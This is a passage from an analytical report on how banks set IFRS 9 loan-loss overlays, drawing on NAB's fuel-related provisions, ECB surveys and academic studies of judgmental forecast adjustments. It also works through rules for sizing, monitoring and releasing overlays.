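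The sector adjustments are overlays in the ordinary sense. NAB created new ones for agriculture, manufacturing, and transport and storage, and increased those for construction and commercial property, because it expected trouble with the supply and cost of fuel. The announcement doesn't give the amount for each sector or any probabilities of default, and it doesn't explain how NAB avoided double-counting losses already covered by the higher downside weight.

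NAB released the A$53m of adjustments for tourism, hospitality and entertainment, and other sectors because the risks either had not materialised or were "now reflected in underlying provisioning". Releasing the adjustments for risks already reflected there removed an overlap, which is the subtraction step from the worked example.

The new overlays don't seem to have moved many loans to Stage 2, which held 20.7% of NAB's loans in September 2025 and 20.6% in March 2026. Repayments and improved ratings may have offset some transfers, and loans from the affected sectors may already have been in Stage 2. Still, the share would probably have risen if NAB had collectively moved a large part of its transport and farm loans.

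NAB (2026) left its scenario weights and sector assumptions unchanged in the following quarter, but conditions then worsened. *IBTimes AU's NAB Shares Rebound After Worst Day Since 2025* (2026) put the charge for the full year to September at A$1.55bn, well above analysts' expectations. The charge included A$403m of additional forward-looking provisions. If that figure is comparable with the A$300m NAB had booked by March, the bank added about A$100m after that.

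Much of the trouble came from falling house prices instead. NAB's March baseline had house prices rising by 6.9% in the year to September. Home values in the state capitals fell by 8.1% in the seven months to the end of October, according to *The Business Times' Westpac CEO says buyers waiting for lower prices as housing downturn deepens* (2026). Interest rates had risen four times, and in May the government had announced the end of generous tax concessions for property. *HeadTopics' NAB posts $6.14 billion profit as overdue home loan repayments rise*, a digest of press reports, lists falling house prices, loan growth and weaker business loans among the bank's reasons for the higher charge.

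NAB's housing provisions had risen only from A$1,296m to A$1,303m in March, while its business provisions rose by A$204m. The heavy downside weight gave mortgages some protection, but the overlays were for fuel. The tax change was announced in May, so NAB had little basis to provision for it in March. It is still unknown whether the fuel overlays were the right size, because the published reasons for the charge don't separate hauliers and farmers from other businesses.

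### How euro-area banks build their overlays

The best evidence on ordinary practice comes from the ECB, which sent 51 banks detailed questionnaires in November 2022 and November 2023. Depending on the risk, 53% to 76% of banks used overlays in the second round, 12% to 21% relied mainly on their old macro models, and 2% to 30% either ignored the risk or called it immaterial without proper analysis.

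The ECB saw the most progress on climate and environmental risks, where the share of banks making provisions rose from 16% to 55%. It had sent banks individual recommendations after the first round and believes these worked.

Banks were worse at deciding which borrowers a risk affected. Only 47% of banks had an interest-rate overlay specifically for commercial property, although rising rates hurt these borrowers more than most. A third of all banks relied excessively on purely subjective judgement and had no sound process for handling information. These banks might well name the right risk but then choose the size of the overlay without anything like the stressed accounts in the example.

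In the first round, McCaul and Walter counted 31 banks that applied all their overlays to the total ECL, and only eight that applied overlays to PDs. By the second round, a year later, the share of banks whose adjustments at least partly affected staging had risen from 43% to 49%, and the share that assessed stages collectively had risen from 29% to 38%. This is slow progress, given that the ECB considers it a breach of IFRS 9 to count a risk in the ECL but ignore it in staging.

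Part of the problem may be who builds the overlays. The ECB found that 44% of banks had no clear division of tasks and gave their finance and business units little or no role. Risk departments know the models, but the people who know which hauliers have surcharge clauses usually work in the business units. The ECB would also give accountants a larger role, since they "have dealt with risks that cannot be modelled statistically for centuries".

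Banks can also easily adjust purely subjective overlays for reasons unrelated to expected losses. The ECB found that overlays tended to be larger at banks with higher profits, a pattern it did not find in model results.

### How large overlays are

In the third quarter of 2022, the banks in the ECB's review held allowances worth 0.43% of their performing loans, and overlays accounted for 0.12 percentage points of this. Overlays still made up roughly a quarter of the allowances at the end of 2023. But the share varied by bank. In September 2022, it ranged from zero to well over 70% of a bank's allowance on performing loans, with a median of 27%. The ECB doubts that differences in risk explain all of this variation, and partly blames unsubstantiated methods.

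*Forvis Mazars' Financial reporting of European banks* (2026), a study by an accounting firm, gives a much lower figure. Overlays made up 9% of loan allowances at 26 large European banking groups in 2025, down from 10% in 2024.

The two figures have different denominators. The ECB divides overlays by the allowance on performing loans only, whereas Forvis Mazars divides them by the allowance on all loans at amortised cost, including those in default. Defaulted loans need large allowances but few overlays, because the bank no longer has to forecast whether they will default. Suppose a bank has an allowance of 40m on performing loans, including 10m of overlays, and an allowance of 60m on defaulted loans, with no overlays. Overlays are then 25% of the allowance by the ECB's measure and 10% by Forvis Mazars's.

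The samples also differ. The ECB chose about half the banks it supervises, balanced across countries, and gave them all the same definition of an overlay. Forvis Mazars used the annual reports of large groups, which don't share a definition. The data are also two years apart. The ECB saw no downward trend up to the end of 2023, while Forvis Mazars reports a continuing decline. Both findings can be right. In February 2026, d-fine wrote that some euro-area banks still had adjustments at 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak.

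In August 2026, NAB reported almost A$2bn of forward-looking provisions, nearly two-fifths of its collective provisions. That total includes the effect of its scenarios and their weights, much of which the ECB would count as part of the model.

### Whether more information raises provisions

Drawing on its review, the ECB argues more broadly that loan losses are one-sided and skewed, and that provisions therefore increase as a bank gathers and uses more information. If so, banks have "natural incentives" not to improve their methods, because better methods would reduce their profits.

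If a bank's estimate of losses is unbiased, new information can't raise it as a general rule. Some information will raise the estimate and some will lower it, and the changes must average out to zero. If the bank could predict that further research would raise its estimate, it should have booked the increase already. Skewness doesn't alter this, because the expected loss already includes the small chance of a very large loss. NAB's release of A$53m is an ordinary example of new information lowering a provision.

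The argument works better for banks whose estimates are already biased. A bank that considers only the most likely outcome, or calculates one PD for an average borrower, will usually set aside too little for losses. It will set aside more once it adds bad scenarios or separates hauliers from other firms. The ECB found many such banks, so it may well be right about them.

The ECB's stronger argument is based on staging and applies even if estimates of PD are unbiased. Suppose a bank applies the staging rule from the earlier example to 100m of three-year loans with an original PD of 2% and an LGD of 40%. It now estimates an average PD of 3% a year, so all the loans stay in Stage 1 and the ECL is 1.2m. Then the bank learns that half of the borrowers have a PD of 1% and the other half 5%. The average is still 3%, but the weaker half moves to Stage 2, and the ECL rises to about 3.1m.

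More information can also lower provisions. Suppose the average PD is 5%, so that all the loans are in Stage 2 and the ECL is 5.7m. If the bank learns that half of the borrowers have a PD of 1% and the other half 9%, the stronger half returns to Stage 1 and the ECL falls to about 5.1m. More information therefore tends to raise provisions when most loans are in Stage 1, as they are at most banks, but it can lower them when the bank has already moved a whole sector to Stage 2.

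The ECB supports its argument by comparing banks. Those that didn't connect overlays to staging had lower allowances relative to their loans, fewer loans in Stage 2 and fewer transfers into it. McCaul and Walter had found a similar, statistically significant gap in the first round of questionnaires between the 31 banks with overlays only on the total and the eight with overlays on PDs. But a bank with safe borrowers needs smaller allowances and also has less reason to build elaborate overlays, so the comparison can't show that poor methods caused the low provisions. Comparing each bank before and after it improved its method would be more convincing. The ECB's questionnaires could allow this for the few banks that began linking their overlays to staging between the two rounds.

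## How accurate judgmental adjustments are

An overlay improves a loss forecast if the banker has found something important that the model leaves out and judges its effect reasonably well. A bank that reads its hauliers' contracts may do both. It is hard to check whether banks usually do, because hardly any public data separate overlays from model output and record the later losses on the same loans. Most of the evidence on banks is therefore indirect, and some of the best evidence on adjustments comes from other fields.

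### The broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overriding a formula. In his example, a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows he has just broken his leg. The doctor should ignore the formula, even without data on professors with broken legs.

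A bank may know a decisive fact about a novel risk that its loss model lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. It may know, for instance, that a tariff starts next month and which of its clients export. But Meehl's example is unusually clear because both the fact and its effect are beyond doubt. A bank may be certain that diesel has become more expensive and still have to guess how many hauliers will default.

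People also mistake weaker evidence for a broken leg. Suppose the professor goes to the cinema on 90 evenings out of 100, so a formula that always predicts he will go is right 90 times. He has a broken leg on two of the other ten evenings. A friend who overrides the formula only on those two is right 92 times. If the friend also overrides it on ten other evenings because the professor looks tired, and he goes anyway on eight of them, the friend gains two correct predictions but loses eight, and is right only 86 times.

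Overriding a yes-or-no forecast improves accuracy only if the override is right more than half the time. An overlay can help even when the extra loss is unlikely, because a bank that sees a 30% chance of the loss can book 30% of it. This makes the forecast more accurate on average if the 30% is roughly right, which the bank can learn only from a record of earlier judgements.

Experts have a poor record against formulas. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. The experts did even worse relative to the formula when they had interviewed the people concerned. The extra information evidently gave them more bad reasons to depart from the formula than good ones. However,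 these studies mostly compared an expert's prediction with a formula's, whereas a banker adjusts a model's result.

### Overlays and bank profits

Unlike Meehl's doctor, bankers also have a stake in the forecast, because it changes their own bank's reported profit. The ECB compared provisions with profits before provisions for 51 banks at the end of 2023, measuring both as a percentage of performing loans. Provisions made through overlays rose with profit, a relationship that was statistically significant at the 95% level, while provisions from the models showed no correlation with profit. The ECB took this as a sign that banks had used overlays to manage their earnings.

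Suppose a bank expects to lose 10m every year, and its model also estimates 10m. Before provisions it earns 40m in a good year and 20m in a bad one, so provisions equal to the expected loss would leave profits of 30m and 10m. If it adds an overlay of 5m in the good year and releases it in the bad one, it reports 25m and 15m and looks steadier to investors. In a sample of banks that do this, some having a good year and others a bad one, overlays would rise with profit but model provisions would not.

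One innocent explanation is that riskier borrowers pay higher interest, so a bank that lends to them earns more before provisions and should also expect larger losses. But loss models rank borrowers by risk, so model provisions should then rise with profit as well. They were not correlated with profit, which counts against this explanation unless the profitable banks took extra risk that the models missed.

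Interest rates may have been that kind of risk in 2023. A bank with many floating-rate loans earned more as rates rose, but its borrowers had to make larger payments. If the bank's old macro model had no interest-rate variable, the bank would have shown high profits, ordinary model provisions and a good reason for a large overlay. The ECB drew a simple trendline and reports no adjustment for loan type, so its chart can't distinguish such a justified overlay from earnings management.

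Provisions can correlate with profit even when no manager is involved. In *Expected Loan Loss Provisioning*, Lu and Nikolaev (2019) built a statistical model of US banks' expected losses, and the model's provisions rose with earnings more strongly than the banks' reported provisions did. This undermines any inference from the correlation alone, though it doesn't explain why overlays and model provisions differed in the ECB's sample.

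The difference between overlays and model provisions may be weaker than it looks, because the ECB reports that the overlay slope is significant but gives no test of the gap between the two slopes. Suppose the slope for overlays were 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04, and the slope for model provisions were 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. Only the overlay slope would be statistically significant, but the gap would be 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.06, which could easily be chance.

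The link between profit and total provisions seems to persist over several years. *IFRS 9 Impairment Provisioning Determinants* (Puuska, 2025), a master's thesis covering 127 European banks from late 2018 to mid-2024, found that provisions rose with income before impairments. It found no sign that banks with less capital provisioned less. Because the thesis used total provisions, it can't show whether overlays were responsible. Earnings management probably explains some of the pattern in the ECB's chart, since the motive is strong and overlays are easy to change, but a chart for one date can't show how much.

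### Discretion in German banks' ratings

Managers can also influence a model's results by changing the ratings that go into it. Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model*, found a way to detect this in Germany. Some German banks, mainly those with listed securities, have to apply IFRS 9, while most others use national accounting rules that didn't change. Many companies borrow from both groups. The Bundesbank's credit register covers corporate borrowers with loans of at least €1m and includes each bank's own estimate of the borrower's probability of default (PD). The PD describes the company rather than the loan, so two banks should reach similar figures for the same company.

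Bischof and colleagues compared 81 IFRS banks with 470 others, before the IFRS banks began preparing for the new standard in 2016 and again when it took effect in 2018. They converted the PDs into ratings and assigned each loan to a stage by the usual industry rules. Under those rules, a loan that started at investment grade moves to Stage 2 if its rating falls below investment grade, and a loan that started lower moves if its rating drops by two or more notches.

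Between the two periods, the IFRS banks became 7.3 percentage points less likely than the other banks to place the same borrower in Stage 2. About 21% of their loans would otherwise have been in Stage 2, so roughly a third of those loans were not placed there. Bischof and colleagues estimate that this reduced the intended effect of the new provisions by about 24%.

Better information about borrowers probably does not explain the gap. The gap was concentrated at the investment-grade line, where a downgrade requires the bank to provision for lifetime losses, and it disappeared more than one notch away. It was also wider for loans with longer maturities, which would have needed the largest extra provisions, and narrower at well-capitalised banks. The two groups did not diverge on loans already in default, for which the new standard changed little.

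The design is limited because the IFRS banks were much larger than the others and Bischof and colleagues had to infer the stages from the ratings. They also compare one bank's rating with another's rather than with later defaults, so the estimate measures a difference in behaviour more directly than it measures error. Even so, the clustering at the line is persuasive evidence that banks distorted their ratings.

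Replacing overlays with models would therefore not remove managers' discretion, and it would change the direction of the likely bias. Banks that want steady profits have reason to overprovide in good years, as the ECB suspects, but banks that want to protect their capital have reason to underprovide in any year. A supervisor who corrected every judgmental figure in the same direction would often make the figures less accurate.

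### Overreaction in US banks' loss forecasts

Judgement can fail even when forecasters have no reason to prefer a particular answer. *Imperfect Expectations in Loan Loss Forecasts* (Bhojraj, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2025) studied confidential forecasts that 22 large US banks gave their regulators from 2014 to 2022. Each bank predicted its net charge-offs, as a share of loans, for each of the next nine quarters. The study used the banks' baseline scenarios, which the banks had little reason to distort because investors never saw them and they did not determine capital requirements.

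The test relates each forecast's error to the bank's latest revision:

actual − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − forecast a year earlier)

If a bank uses new information well, its revisions shouldn't predict its errors, and b should be zero. A negative b means outcomes tend to fall short of forecasts that were revised upward, so the bank has overreacted. The estimate was −0.54. If a bank raised its forecast of quarterly charge-offs from 0.10% to 0.20% of loans, the outcome would on average be about 0.15%, leaving aside the constant a, so the bank should have raised its forecast only about half as far.

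The forecasts were also too pessimistic on average in every year, and more than three-quarters of them were too high. The median overestimate was 0.018% of loans, about a quarter of the median charge-off rate.

The pandemic alone does not explain the overreaction, because b was −0.65 for forecasts made up to 2017, compared with about −0.8 for those made in 2020. Bhojraj and colleagues point out that banks made most of their 2020 forecasts at the end of the year, when they already knew about the government's relief measures. But the banks could not have known that Congress would pass another large package in March 2021, so some of the error in their 2020 forecasts may have been bad luck.

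Random mistakes can also produce a negative b. If a bank's new forecast happens to be too high, the revision will be too high and the outcome will fall below the forecast, even if the bank doesn't systematically overreact. Bhojraj and colleagues therefore related the error for one quarter to the revision for a neighbouring quarter. The link disappeared for forecasts one and two quarters ahead but remained, at −0.37 to −0.51, for forecasts three to five quarters ahead. This check assumes that random mistakes in neighbouring quarters are unrelated, which is doubtful when the same people and models produce both forecasts. In either case, the practical advice is to make smaller revisions, because they would reduce both kinds of error.

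The banks submitted a single forecast that combined their models with their judgement, so the overreaction could come from either. In the pandemic, overlays may have reduced an overreaction that came from the models. The banks' house-price forecasts are weak evidence that people were partly responsible. Banks overreacted in those forecasts too. The overreaction was 22% to 28% larger in the cities where they had the most branches, although one of the three estimates behind this range isn't statistically significant. Staff probably pay more attention to news from cities they know well.

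Overreaction also affected the accounts, mainly at banks that had adopted CECL. Their lifetime loss estimates rely on the distant quarters, where the overreaction was strongest.

### Statistical estimates against banks' provisions

The case for trusting models more than bankers rests partly on work by Lu and Nikolaev. Their model uses data on each bank and the economy to predict the bank's charge-off rate for each of the next five years. It applies each rate to the loans that remain after earlier losses and discounts the results. For example, with 1,000m of loans and rates of 1% and then 2%, the expected loss before discounting is 10m in the first year and 19.8m in the second.

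These estimates explained US banks' actual losses much better than the allowances the banks reported, which had very little power to predict losses over several years. The banks whose allowances fell furthest short of the model's estimates at the end of 2007 had worse share prices and slower loan growth in the 2008 crisis.

The comparison is unfair to the bankers, however. The data run from 1991 to 2017, when the incurred-loss rules still stopped US banks from provisioning for defaults they expected years ahead. Lu and Nikolaev also fitted their model mainly to the years they tested it on. They report similar results on later data, but a model fitted to the 2008 crisis has an advantage in explaining it.

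In *The Implications of Credit Risk Modeling for Banks' Loan Loss Provisions*, Bhat, Ryan and Vyas (2019) avoided that unfairness by comparing banks that all followed the same rules. They searched US banks' annual reports from 1995 to 2009 for signs that a bank modelled its past losses statistically or stress-tested its loans against severe scenarios. They then checked how well each bank's provisions predicted its charge-offs over the next two and four quarters.

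Banks that disclosed statistical modelling had more predictive provisions for property loans in stable periods, but not for property loans in downturns or for business loans at any time. Banks that disclosed stress tests had more predictive provisions for both kinds of loan, but only in downturns. These results fit the theory that statistics work best with many similar loans in ordinary conditions, and they also support the use of careful judgement. Bankers may base a stress test on a past crisis or use expert judgement to imagine one that hasn't happened, much as a bank builds an overlay from stressed accounts.

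The evidence on stress tests is limited. Few banks disclosed them, and those that did were usually large and sophisticated, so they may have forecast better for other reasons. Bhat and colleagues control for many differences between banks, but a bank can also use a method without disclosing it.

Both studies include the 2007–09 crisis, the closest either comes to an unprecedented shock. House prices fell across the United States, which few banks had in their data, but losses still rose with unemployment, as in earlier recessions. Neither study covers the pandemic, when losses stopped rising with unemployment, or an energy shortage or trade war of the kind for which banks now use overlays. The advantage of statistical models in these studies is therefore weak evidence about such risks. Statistical modelling also did not help in downturns, which is a reason for caution.

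### Adjustments to sales and economic forecasts

Companies that forecast sales have the records that banks lack. Their software forecasts sales of each product, a planner adjusts the forecast, and within weeks or months the company can compare both versions with actual sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to improve it more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

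The harm from small adjustments is surprising because they have little room to overshoot. An adjustment reduces the error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the original error. If software predicts sales of 100 and the company sells 120, any upward adjustment of less than 40 helps. Small adjustments must therefore have often gone in the wrong direction, presumably because planners were reacting to noise. Planners who make large changes more often have relevant information that is missing from the software's forecast, such as a promotion or the loss of a customer.

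Banks can apply the lesson about the size of adjustments more safely than the one about their direction. Planners who raised sales forecasts were probably optimistic about their products. An optimistic banker would lower a loss forecast, so the same bias is a reason to suspect downward overlays. A banker who wants to save profit for a bad year is tempted to raise the forecast instead. Planners also get feedback on many products every month, so they have far more chances to learn than a banker who builds an overlay for one trade war.

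*Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?* (Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell, 2021) examines density forecasts of UK growth and inflation, which give a probability for every possible outcome instead of a single number. The paper treats the difference between professional forecasters' densities and those of statistical models as judgement. It tests separately whether judgement improves the forecast's centre, spread and skew (the balance between upside and downside risks).

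Overall, the statistical models were hard to beat. Judgement about the centre of the forecast distribution tended to help at short horizons and when uncertainty was unusually high. Judgement about the spread made short-range forecasts worse, although it sometimes improved forecasts of extreme outcomes further ahead. Judgement about skew generally made forecasts worse.

These results support using overlays for a sudden shock, since people seem to improve forecasts most in the near term and when uncertainty is high. They give less support to setting scenario weights by judgement. When National Australia Bank raised the weight of its downside scenario to 45%, it was making a judgement about skew, and its provisions were very sensitive to that weight. Professional forecasters were bad at such judgements even for growth and inflation, which they forecast regularly.

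### A test of overlays against later losses

None of the banking studies compares a model's forecasts, with and without an overlay, to the later losses on the same loans. Few banks publish the data outsiders would need to do this. Bhojraj and colleagues note that property and casualty insurers report their estimated losses for each accident year, so anyone can check an old estimate against later ones. Banks publish no comparable reserve estimates by year of lending. Their total allowance changes with every new loan and repayment, so later losses don't show whether an earlier allowance was right.

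To test an overlay properly, a bank would fix a list of loans on the reporting date. For each group of borrowers, it would separately record the model's loss estimate and the overlay, along with the period they cover. It would then follow only those loans and count the losses from defaults within that period. The table applies this test to the diesel overlay from the earlier example. The actual losses are invented, and all amounts are one-year losses in millions.

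| Group | Model | Overlay | Model plus overlay | Actual loss | Model's error | Error with overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauliers | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | −2.2 | +0.8 |
| Farms | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Other firms | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | 10.0 | 3.6 | 13.6 | 12.4 | −2.4 | +1.2 |

The overlay halved the error on the total, but all of the improvement came from the hauliers. For farms, the model alone was more accurate.

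With many such groups from many banks, researchers could estimate

actual loss − model's forecast = a + b × overlay

with each amount as a percentage of the group's loans. If b is 1, the overlays were the right size on average. A value between 0 and 1 means that they went in the right direction but were too large, and a value above 1 that they were too small. If b is zero, the overlays added nothing useful. The three groups in the table give a b of about 0.8.

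The same data would test the ECB's suspicion about earnings. If profitable banks built large overlays because they faced more risk, their loans should later have lost more. If they were setting aside profit for later years, their overlays should have exceeded the extra losses by a wider margin than other banks' did.

Such a test would provide less evidence than two hundred independent cases, because the two hundred hauliers all face the same diesel price, so researchers would need overlays for several different shocks. They would also need to know what the banks assumed at the time, since an overlay may look too large only because the price soon fell back. A bank may also respond to its own overlay by restructuring the hauliers' debts, which could prevent some of the losses it predicted.

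Supervisors are better placed than outsiders to run the test. The ECB has already collected overlay amounts from banks, and credit registers such as the Bundesbank's track individual corporate loans. Supervisors would still need each overlay broken down by group of borrowers, which many banks could not supply because they add a single amount to the total.

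## When to add an overlay and when to remove it

A bank can't wait for supervisors to run such a test before it sets its next allowance. At each reporting date it has to decide how much to trust its model and how much to trust its own judgement, knowing only roughly how accurate each is. In ordinary years the model is usually more accurate. After a shock it may be much less accurate, and the bank then has good reason to use a judgement it would otherwise have ignored.

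### How much of a judgement to apply

Suppose actual losses will differ from the model's forecast by an amount e, in millions. On average e is zero, and its variance is τ², so τ is the typical size of the model's error. The bank's judgement is an estimate of e with some noise added. The noise also averages zero, has a variance of σ² and is unrelated to e. If the bank adds a share k of its judgement to the model's forecast, the average squared error is

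(1 − k)²τ² + k²σ²

With no adjustment (k = 0) this is τ², and with a full adjustment (k = 1) it is σ². A full adjustment therefore helps only if σ² is below τ². The share that gives the smallest error is

k = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

and any share below twice this one is better than no adjustment at all. The table compares an ordinary year with a year after a shock that makes the model's typical error six times as large.

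| | Familiar conditions | After a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the model, τ | 10 | 60 |
| Typical error of the judgement, σ | 20 | 20 |
| Squared error with no adjustment | 100 | 3,600 |
| Squared error with full adjustment | 400 | 400 |
| Best share to apply | 20% | 90% |
| Squared error with the best share | 80 | 360 |

If the bank's staff think losses will exceed the model's forecast by 30m, the bank should add 6m in familiar conditions and 27m after the shock, even though the staff's judgment is equally good in both cases.

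Adjusting too little after a shock adds far more error than adjusting too much in a normal year. A bank that still applies 20% of the adjustment after the shock has a squared error of 2,320, compared with 360 if it applies 90%. In a normal year, applying 90% gives a squared error of 325, compared with 80 at 20%. A bank that isn't sure whether the shock has broken its model can average the two values of τ², weighted by their probabilities. A full adjustment is then better than none once the chance of a broken model exceeds about 9%, although half an adjustment is better still at that point.

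People also judge less well in strange conditions, so the example overstates the accuracy of the bank's staff. If σ rises to 50 after the shock, the best share of the adjustment to apply falls from 90% to 59%. If σ rises to 60, applying the full adjustment is no better than applying none, but applying half still cuts the squared error from 3,600 to 1,800.

Bias does more damage than noise. If the staff's judgement is also 20m too high on average, the squared error of a full adjustment doubles to 800 in both columns. This matters little in familiar conditions, because the bank should then apply only 11% of the judgement, which gives a squared error of 89. After the shock the bank still needs the judgement, and even at the best share of 82% the squared error is about 655. The allowance would also be some 16m too high on average, which conflicts with the unbiased estimate that IFRS 9 requires.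 Across 25 overlays, independent noise of 20m each adds up to a typical error of 100m, but a bias of 20m each adds up to 500m.

A bank that has measured its bias can subtract it before applying the rule. In the regression of model errors on overlays described earlier, the coefficient b estimates the best share and the constant a shows the effect of bias, provided the bank booked its full judgement each time. If the model's forecasts have been too low for years, for example after a location shift, the bank should correct that average error before applying the rule to what remains.

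The bank can use its model's past errors to estimate τ for ordinary years. It has no past errors for an unprecedented shock, so it needs other signs that the model has become less accurate.

### Operating boundaries as a trigger

An operating boundary gives the earliest practical sign that a loss model may need an overlay. When developers build the model, they record the range of each economic input in their data. Each quarter, the bank compares current conditions and its forecasts with those ranges. The figures below are for an imaginary mortgage model.

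| Input | Range in the data | Now | Forecast for next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 3.8% to 6.5% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Inflation | 0% to 3% | 2.8% | 8% |
| Central bank's interest rate | 0.1% to 1% | 0.75% | 3.5% |
| Change in house prices over a year | −2% to +10% | +9% | −4% |

A bank that checked only current conditions would see nothing wrong, even though three of the four forecasts are outside the boundary. The allowance depends on the forecasts, so the bank should check every scenario in the same way. A severe scenario may well be outside the boundary even in calm years, in which case its PD always depends partly on judgement.

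Separate ranges miss unusual combinations. Suppose unemployment and interest rates moved in opposite directions in the data, with a correlation ρ of −0.8, and both are now forecast to be 1.5 standard deviations above average. Neither forecast is remarkable by itself. A common measure of joint distance, with u and v as the two deviations, is

D² = (u² + v² − 2ρuv) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here D is about 4.7. If one input were 1.5 above its average and the other 1.5 below, as in a typical recession in the data, D would be only 1.6.

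The recorded range can also be too wide. A US bank whose data include spring 2020 could count 13% unemployment as familiar, even though payment holidays and benefits kept defaults down then. The bank would be safer leaving such quarters out of the range, or setting the boundary where the data become sparse.

When a forecast is outside the boundary, the bank should test how the model behaves there. It can raise unemployment in steps, check that losses keep rising at a believable rate, and repeat the test with other formulas that fit the same history. The three curves compared earlier gave PDs of 29%, 38% and 53% for an economy far worse than any on record. With an LGD of 40%, estimated losses on 1,000m of loans would range from 116m to 212m. That spread is a rough guide to how large τ has become, but it probably understates τ because all three curves could be wrong in the same direction.

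A breach of the boundary is a reason to give judgement more weight, but it doesn't show whether losses will be higher or lower than the model's forecast. In 2020, for example, the right overlay was often negative.

### Failures inside the boundary

Operating boundaries do not detect a change in the link between the economy and default. In the earlier example of the indebted households, every input stayed inside its range. Boundaries also do not detect a driver that is missing from the model. If a model has no tariff input, it has no recorded range against which to check a new tariff.

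For these failures, the bank has to watch its borrowers. In a draft of its model-risk rules, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2022) proposed that banks set a limit on how far a model could deviate from expectation. If a model exceeded that limit, the bank would use alternative models, review the model and its overlays more closely, and recalibrate or rebuild the model if necessary. The regulator softened its escalation rules in the final version, so the proposal is better read as a sensible design than as a requirement.

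Tolerances based on defaults work well only for large groups. A bank with 200 hauliers and a PD of 2% a year expects one default a quarter. If it investigates whenever it sees four or more, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of quarters. But if the true PD doubles to 4%, it will see four or more defaults in only 14% of quarters, so it has less than an even chance of noticing within a year. The bank also needs indicators that move before defaults do, such as cash balances, overdraft use and late payments to suppliers.

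UK banks are at very different points in adopting these checks. In his letter of September 2025, which drew on reports from the auditors of the major banks and building societies, Bailey gave the example of a model trained during low inflation that may not work when inflation is high. He wanted banks to monitor boundaries for all new and recalibrated models so that governance committees could challenge whether the overlays were complete. The better banks also tracked mortgage borrowers whose repayments were high relative to income, and reassessed company loans more often as they approached maturity. Banks were still at an early stage in assessing geopolitical and trade risks. ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, expected the regulator to want much more developed assessments for the 2025 year-end.

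A year later, progress was still uneven. According to Mondaq's *Money Covered* (2026), the regulator noted better monitoring in its letter of 30 September 2026, but emphasised how quickly models respond to emerging risks and whether banks find problems early enough to act. Mondaq's summary doesn't mention operating boundaries, so it doesn't show whether the banks that had none in 2025 have since adopted them.

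### An estimate or a safety margin

The variance rule treats an allowance that is 10m too high as equally bad as one that is 10m too low. Many bankers and supervisors would disagree, because a bank can more easily survive an allowance that is too high. Suppose a bank considers each million of shortfall three times as costly as each million of excess. It should then choose an allowance that has a 75% chance of being enough. After the shock in the example, the typical remaining error at the best share is 19m. If this error is normally distributed, the bank would add about 13m to its estimate, compared with 6m in a normal year.

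The extra 13m is a safety margin that the bank doesn't expect to lose, so it doesn't belong in an unbiased ECL. A margin may still be wise, just as an AI developer may restrict a system it expects to be safe. Banks already hold capital for this purpose, separately from the ECL. Bailey, in *Building a banking regime for the future*, gives three reasons for requiring capital: to absorb unexpected losses, to let banks support customers through downturns, and to make a failure orderly.

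In the three-scenario example, the ECL was 9.6m and the loss in the severe downturn was 24m. The bank needs 14.4m of capital to cover the difference. If it added the 14.4m to its allowance instead, it would report 14.4m less profit this year. In the more likely scenarios, it would report more profit later, when it released the money. An investor would see a bad year followed by a recovery, although the borrowers had experienced neither.

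Uncertainty can legitimately raise the loss estimate, which makes it harder to tell a justified increase from an unjustified one. A wider range of economic forecasts raises the average probability of default (PD), and that increase is part of the expected loss. The bank can show this by writing down the scenarios and their weights, which it can't do for an amount added "because times are uncertain".

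India's Axis Bank booked a provision of the second kind in early 2026. Business Standard reports that the bank set aside a one-time ₹2,000 crore (₹20bn) on loans in good standing to "pre-fund any impact from West Asia". The provision was precautionary and not linked to new trouble among borrowers. New bad loans had fallen to ₹4,700 crore in the quarter, from ₹6,000 crore in the previous one. Indian banks were not yet under ECL rules, so Axis Bank did not have to show that it expected to lose this amount.

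IFRS 9 would allow a provision before any trouble was visible. If Axis Bank saw a 20% chance of ₹10,000 crore in extra losses, a provision of ₹2,000 crore would equal the expected loss. But the bank would have to identify the exposed borrowers and justify the 20%. The phrase "any impact" specifies neither borrowers nor a probability, so it describes a margin.

The timing also shows why accountants distrust margins. In the same quarter, Axis Bank received a tax credit of ₹2,190 crore, which offset the provision, and reported profit was flat compared with a year earlier. The conflict in the Middle East was a legitimate reason to be careful, but the tax credit also made the provision easier to absorb. An outsider can't tell how much each contributed to the decision, or predict when the bank will release the provision, since it isn't tied to a particular event.

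### Setting the conditions for release

On the day a bank books an overlay, it should decide what would make it release the overlay. If it waits, its managers will know how the year's profit looks when they choose the timing, and they will be most tempted to release the overlay when profit is low. For the diesel overlay built earlier, the bank could record these conditions.

| Assumption | Evidence to watch for | What the bank then does |
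|---|---|---|
| Diesel costs 30% more | Price within 5% of its old level for three months | Recalculates borrowers' accounts at the new price |
| Half of the hauliers have fixed prices | Contracts coming up for renewal | Lowers the PD of hauliers that win a fuel surcharge |
| Ratings don't yet reflect the shock | New annual accounts | Removes the overlay from each loan with an updated rating |
| The shock lasts one year | Twelve months have passed | Lets the overlay lapse unless staff justify a new estimate |

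These conditions should trigger a review of the overlay, not its automatic release, and the burden of proof should be on whoever wants to keep it. For example, diesel might return to its old price after several hauliers have used up their cash, and those hauliers would still be at risk. IFRS 9 requires an unbiased estimate at every reporting date, so a bank can't ignore a real risk because a deadline has passed, or keep an overlay merely because nobody has proved it unnecessary.

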